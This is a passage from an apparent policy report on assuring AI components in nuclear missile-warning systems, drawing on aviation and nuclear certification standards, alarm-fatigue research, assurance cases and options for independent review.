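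### How people read numbers, words and alarms

Budescu and colleagues tested how people read the UN climate panel's reports, which define "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Readers consistently took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their views on climate change affected the figure they chose. Showing the number beside the term made their interpretations more consistent. By analogy, an officer who considers an attack almost impossible may take "medium confidence" to mean a lower probability than an officer who has been expecting war.

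In experiments that van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, numerical ranges lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly, though designers sometimes worry that a range looks weak. Vague verbal warnings about uncertainty lowered trust more. Those readers had no deadline, but a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz came closer to a warning crew's situation. People performed a tracking task while an automated monitor alerted them to possible signals. Alerts graded by likelihood improved how they divided their attention, without necessarily adding to their load. A graded alert can still mislead, as it did when Tao's participants followed an AI's 67% figure even though indicators were calm.

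Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less often or more slowly as more alarms prove false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A crew that did this with the detector in the worked example would act on one alarm in 530 and almost certainly ignore the real one.

The events of June 1980 are ambiguous evidence about alarm fatigue. Bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June, three days after the first false alert, which suggests that a fixed rule can protect against fatigue. But NORAD dismissed the second alarm faster than the first. Either learning or fatigue could explain this, and the response to a false alarm can't show which, because both would lead to the correct decision to dismiss it.

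### A display and its test

The best design evidence also comes from 1980. Hart and Goldwater found that empty sensor screens, patternless numbers and disagreement between command posts exposed the false data. According to Brown's memorandum, officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor indications were on the same boards as the computer's output. By contrast, Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has under two minutes to report and no access to the raw data.

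A crew display should therefore put each sensor family's result next to the combined one, including a radar that ought to have detected the missiles by now and hasn't. It should show what the other command posts are receiving, the time left, and whether any sensor is out or its data unfamiliar. For the chance of attack, a small table would do, here assuming that 1% of false alarms have a common cause:

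| Evidence so far | Ordinary year | Crisis with a 1% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only, radar not yet due | 1 in 530 | 35% |
| Satellites and radar | 16% | 98% |
| Satellites, but a working radar detects nothing | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Evaluators can test this display by randomly assigning crews to it or to one that shows a single percentage, then simulating the same attacks and false alarms for both groups. They should record missed attacks, false alarms accepted as real, and reporting times, and ask each officer how many of 1,000 such alarms would be real. If 60% answer correctly with one display and 80% with the other, about 80 officers per display would usually be enough to detect the difference. Some crews should get a long run of false alarms before a simulated attack, so that the test also measures the effect of fatigue.

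Exercises need a stated prior probability of attack too. If half of them contain an attack, crews will learn to expect an attack half the time, which is the same mistake as trusting the uncorrected 99%. Evaluators can assign each scenario its own probability of attack and score the crews' estimates against it.

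## Choosing an assurance standard

Even after running every test described so far, a developer will lack direct evidence that false attack reports are as rare as a government wants, so someone has to decide what other evidence is good enough. Regulators of airliners and nuclear power plants have made such decisions for decades, because the failures they fear most are also too rare to measure.

### One in a billion per flight hour

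The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. A calculated probability of 3 in a billion can still pass. The FAA treats these figures as guidelines and says that meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

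*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives two explanations for the figure of one in a billion hours. The first assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none of them should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur about once in a billion hours. The second starts from older aircraft, which had a serious accident about once in a million hours, with a tenth of those accidents caused by system failures. Dividing the rate of accidents from system failures among the same 100 failures also gives one in a billion hours, so on this account the target only kept new aircraft as safe as old ones.

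Fleets have since grown. With 5,000 aircraft of one type and the other assumptions unchanged, there would be about 50 catastrophic failures if each of the 100 failure conditions occurred at exactly its maximum allowed rate. Airliners have far fewer than that, so most of their safety must come from something other than the numerical limit.

For software, the FAA relies on disciplined development. It accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and in *AC 20-115D* (2017) it asks developers to meet all the objectives that an industry standard, DO-178C, sets for the software's level. The level depends on how bad a failure would be. In the previous edition, DO-178B, the highest level had 66 objectives and the lowest of the four levels with any objectives had 28. The objectives include reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to the code, but none sets a failure rate.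 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

It is puzzling that more checks for correctness should justify a claim about rare failures. Rushby credits the best answer to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, who treat the checks as evidence that the software has no faults at all. If *c* is the confidence that it is fault-free, and *f* is the chance of failure per use if it isn't, then

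$$P(\text{no failure in }n\text{ uses})=c+(1-c)(1-f)^n\;\ge\;c$$

If we are 99% confident that the software is fault-free, the chance that it will never fail is at least 99%, however long it runs. This offers a way around the shortage of test hours, but Rushby was still proposing experiments to validate the theory in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014).

The method has a good record. Rushby wrote in his revised paper that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The code met its requirements. DO-178C checks code against requirements, so it offers little protection when the requirements themselves are dangerous.

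Daniels and Tudor reject estimating software failure rates from hours run without failure. IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, allows this and requires 3 billion failure-free hours (about 342,000 years) to support its highest level at 95% confidence. They object that software failures aren't random. A program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs works perfectly until run 65,536. A detector with this fault that decides every ten minutes would run for about 15 months before failing. The objection is right about faults of this kind, such as the Patriot clock fault in 1991. It is weaker for errors caused by clouds and fires, which vary from day to day much as the formulas assume.

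An aviation rule for latent failures fits missed detections well. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a detector that has stopped recognising launches. The FAA accepts limiting how long such a failure can last, so that this time multiplied by the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If a detector failed this way once in ten years on average, somebody would have to check it with an injected signal about every three and a half days.

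Another FAA rule should not carry over to missile warning. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors, so an analysis may assume that pilots act correctly if they can recognise a warning and have time to respond. Given the evidence on automation bias, a missile warning assessor who made the same assumption would leave out much of the risk.

### What nuclear regulators settled for

Saltini and Pan set a limit of 1 in 10 million a year on accidental launches. As a precedent, they cite a figure in the 1986 policy statement of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's power reactors. Under that figure, a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. They describe it as a benchmark that the NRC had defined, but the NRC's own history of its safety goals shows that the commissioners only proposed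 it "for further staff examination".

In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk analysis was still too uncertain for numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements, even though the plants they had sampled did better than the health goals. The staff meanwhile tried to define the guideline's "large release", but found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. In 1993 the commissioners let them stop trying. The working benchmarks became damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years, with the containment building failing in at most one in ten such accidents. Together, these allow roughly one containment failure in 100,000 years, ten times as many as the 1986 figure allowed.

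The commissioners also left sabotage out of their 1983 goals because they saw no basis for measuring the risk. A numerical limit on accidental launches would similarly leave out the risk that an adversary may try to deceive the missile warning system.

Nuclear plants rely on differently designed backup systems as well as reliability figures. Since 1984, US rules have required pressurised-water reactors to have backup equipment that differs in design from the system that normally shuts the reactor down. The international standard IEC 61226 generally limits the reliability a plant may claim for a single software-based system to about one failure in 10,000 demands. A designer who needs higher reliability has to add another kind of protection, however well the software was developed.

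### Where learned software breaks these methods

DO-178C depends on requirements detailed enough to trace to individual pieces of code. The developer of a learned detector can write "report every intercontinental missile within 60 seconds" but can't break this down into requirements for each of its millions of weights, because no particular weight is responsible for recognising a Russian missile. A reviewer therefore can't trace the requirement to specific weights.

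Code coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. At the highest assurance level, testers must show that their tests exercise every decision in the code, and that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Rushby points out that this also forces developers to write detailed requirements and reveals code that no requirement calls for. A neural network, however, runs on a short loop that multiplies numbers, adds them up and perhaps sets negative results to zero, so a few test images can exercise every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the loop only reads, and an untrained network would reach full coverage just as easily. Counting each artificial neuron as a decision doesn't help, because 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off have too many combinations to test.

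The fault-freeness argument fails as well. Unlike a short program, which can be entirely correct, a learned detector nearly always makes some errors on its test set. The confidence *c* that it has none is therefore close to zero, and the bound is uninformative. Its error rate must then be estimated, which requires the exposure that the aviation method was meant to avoid.

The nuclear method works better for learned components because it never relied on perfect software. An assessor can place one in a fault tree with a cautious failure probability. But even the one-in-10,000 limit assumes high-quality conventional development, and nobody has established a comparable limit for learned software facing conditions outside its training data.

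### How regulators have replied

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in adapting assurance to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance replaces part of the missing traceability with "learning assurance", under which developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and verify the trained model separately from the software that runs it. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA expects to keep learned components out of the two highest assurance levels until there is more experience with them. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

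In 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning. It concentrates on models that developers train and freeze before use. A frozen model would suit a warning filter better than one that kept learning in service.

Nuclear regulators have so far offered principles for AI but no licensing route. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly recommended judging AI by the consequences of its failure and how much autonomy it has. A ranking tool and a system that declares an attack differ in both respects.

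Another option is the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. A standard also contains an argument, but Rushby notes that committees generally leave it unwritten, so nobody may notice when it doesn't fit a new system. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, examines how assurance cases could apply to digital systems. AI researchers have adapted the idea to advanced models. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues distinguished arguments that a system is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it would behave well even if it could cause one.

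An assurance case can be tailored to an unusual system, but a bad one can look convincing. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

### A filter that only ranks

Suppose an AI filter sorts infrared events so that the most likely launches appear at the top of the crew's list. It can't suppress an event or issue a warning. The top claim of the assurance case is that adding the filter doesn't make missed detections or false attack reports more likely.

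| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The filter cannot delete, delay or alter an event | It receives only a copy of the data; testers crash it and feed it nonsense while the older display keeps working | Later maintenance may connect the two |
| It cannot issue an attack report | It has no link to the equipment that writes messages; engineers verify the small sorting program to DO-178C | Hardware that both systems share |
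| Crews examine low-ranked launches in time | Timed trials with launches placed at the bottom of the list | Habits after a year of good rankings |
| A high rank does not make crews accept false alarms | Staged false attacks, with and without the ranking | Behaviour in a real crisis |
| Real launches rank near the top | 299 stored launches, all in the top ten | Attacks unlike the stored launches |

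Safety depends on the first four claims. The fifth, the only one about the learned model's accuracy, mostly determines whether the filter is worth having. Engineers can support the first two with ordinary inspection and conventional software checks, so this design avoids most of the problems with learned weights.

The third claim is the weakest. If 60 events arrive in a burst and an officer spends 30 seconds on each, the officer reaches the last one after about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. A launch at the bottom of the list would then be a missed detection, even though the filter had suppressed nothing. One remedy is a rule that any event the older software would have flagged appears at once, whatever its rank. The filter could then move events up the list but not delay them. This rule would make the claim supportable, but the filter would save the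 crew less work.

### An AI that issues the attack report

If the same model sends attack reports to the command posts by itself, the first two claims in the table are no longer true. The argument then has to depend on the model's accuracy, which it did not need before.

| Claim | Best evidence | What has no support |
|---|---|---|
| False reports are rare enough | Ten years of stored data without one | Any rate below once in 3.3 years |
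| It reports attacks in time | 299 launches detected without a miss | Mass attacks, or sensors disturbed by nuclear explosions |
| No single fault causes a false report | None, unless a separate channel has to agree | The claim itself |
| Crews will catch its errors | Trials with staged failures | Performance after years without a real error |

The fourth claim is weaker than it was for the ranking filter. Crews would receive a verdict instead of a list of events, and the other command posts would receive it at the same time, so a wrong verdict could trigger precautions before anyone had checked it.

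Requiring a conventional radar channel to agree would restore much of the third claim. But the AI would no longer issue the report alone, and the combined system would miss any attack the radar missed. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the ranking filter relies mainly on an argument that it is unable to cause harm, while the issuing AI needs an argument that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is much harder to support with the evidence available in 2026.

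### Four candidate standards

A government could require a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. The main advantage of this standard is that testers can check much of it with paired comparisons, without knowing how often attacks occur. It also has a precedent in the second explanation of the 1-in-a-billion figure. Its main weakness is that it accepts the existing risk, which may already be too high. Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to miss 3% of the launches its predecessor caught, ten updates could lose 26% of the launches the original system caught. Testers should therefore compare every update with the original system.

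**A numerical ceiling** applies to the whole chain and lets designers choose how to meet it, which is an advantage when countries build very different systems. Saltini and Pan borrow an illustration from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, in which a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device. But a launch risk of 1 in 10 million a year can't be observed the way a parachute opening can. The NRC declined to make its own numbers binding, even though it had plant data and decades of risk analysis.

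Requiring **proven independence** from existing channels protects what missile warning already relies on. It matches aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe and would exclude software that merges every feed into one answer. The main weakness is the demand for proof, since regulators disagree even about conventional software. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA won't accept good development alone as protection against a shared fault that disables all flight controls, while the FAA takes a different view of software written separately for that purpose. Hatton's analysis of one experiment found that a majority vote of three program versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, each once in 1,000 runs, the gain would have been about 330-fold. A government could more reasonably demand that the AI use different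 physics, different training data and separate computers from the existing channels, and treat the result as evidence of partial independence.

A major advantage of **excluding AI from certain roles** is that an inspector can largely check compliance by looking at which systems are connected. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, sets a similar threshold, that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. She thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow functions that have redundancy and oversight by design. Current US policy excludes much less. The Federation of American Scientists cites a provision of the 2025 defense authorization act under which AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. AI could give the president a false warning of attack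 without violating this provision.

The main weakness of exclusion is that AI can still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. Saltini warns that errors in intelligence platforms outside the nuclear system could influence those decisions, and the ranking filter could in effect suppress events even though it isn't authorized to. Saltini and Pan object that banning certain kinds of AI doesn't guarantee a low risk of accidental launch. They are right, since the risk may already be high without AI, and a ban would also rule out any AI that reduced it.

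On present evidence, exclusion is the only one of the four standards that a government could apply to an attack-reporting AI without pretending to know its error rate. For the ranking filter, the better choice is to bar it from suppressing or issuing warnings, and then require that the crew perform no worse with the filter than it does today. A numerical ceiling would still help find the weakest part of the chain.

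### Who could check the evidence

Most of the evidence for any of these standards would be classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a risk framework under which the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would do the checking. Both have the access and the expertise, but they would be judging systems that their own department had bought, and the proposal doesn't name an outside reviewer.

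Civil regulators offer two models of review. The FAA lets approved engineers who work for the manufacturer do much of the checking. Rushby defends this arrangement because the engineers know the system better than an outsider could, but critics of Boeing partly blamed it for the 737 MAX failure. At the NRC, a standing committee of outside experts writes letters about the staff's plans. In 1987 the committee rejected the staff's plan for applying the safety goals, and the commissioners sided with the committee. Missile warning has no publicly known equivalent.

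The closest precedent in the weapons field is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to review safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its staff can see classified material. It can't order changes, but it issues recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. A similar board for warning systems could examine the full assurance case and employ its own red team. It would need the power to choose which tests to repeat and members who had not worked on the system.

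The public version could leave out thresholds and sensor details but still state the claims, the number of test launches and quiet years, the errors found, and any reviewer's dissent. In 1980, during the Cold War, Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences at each level, so secrecy doesn't rule out publishing such counts.
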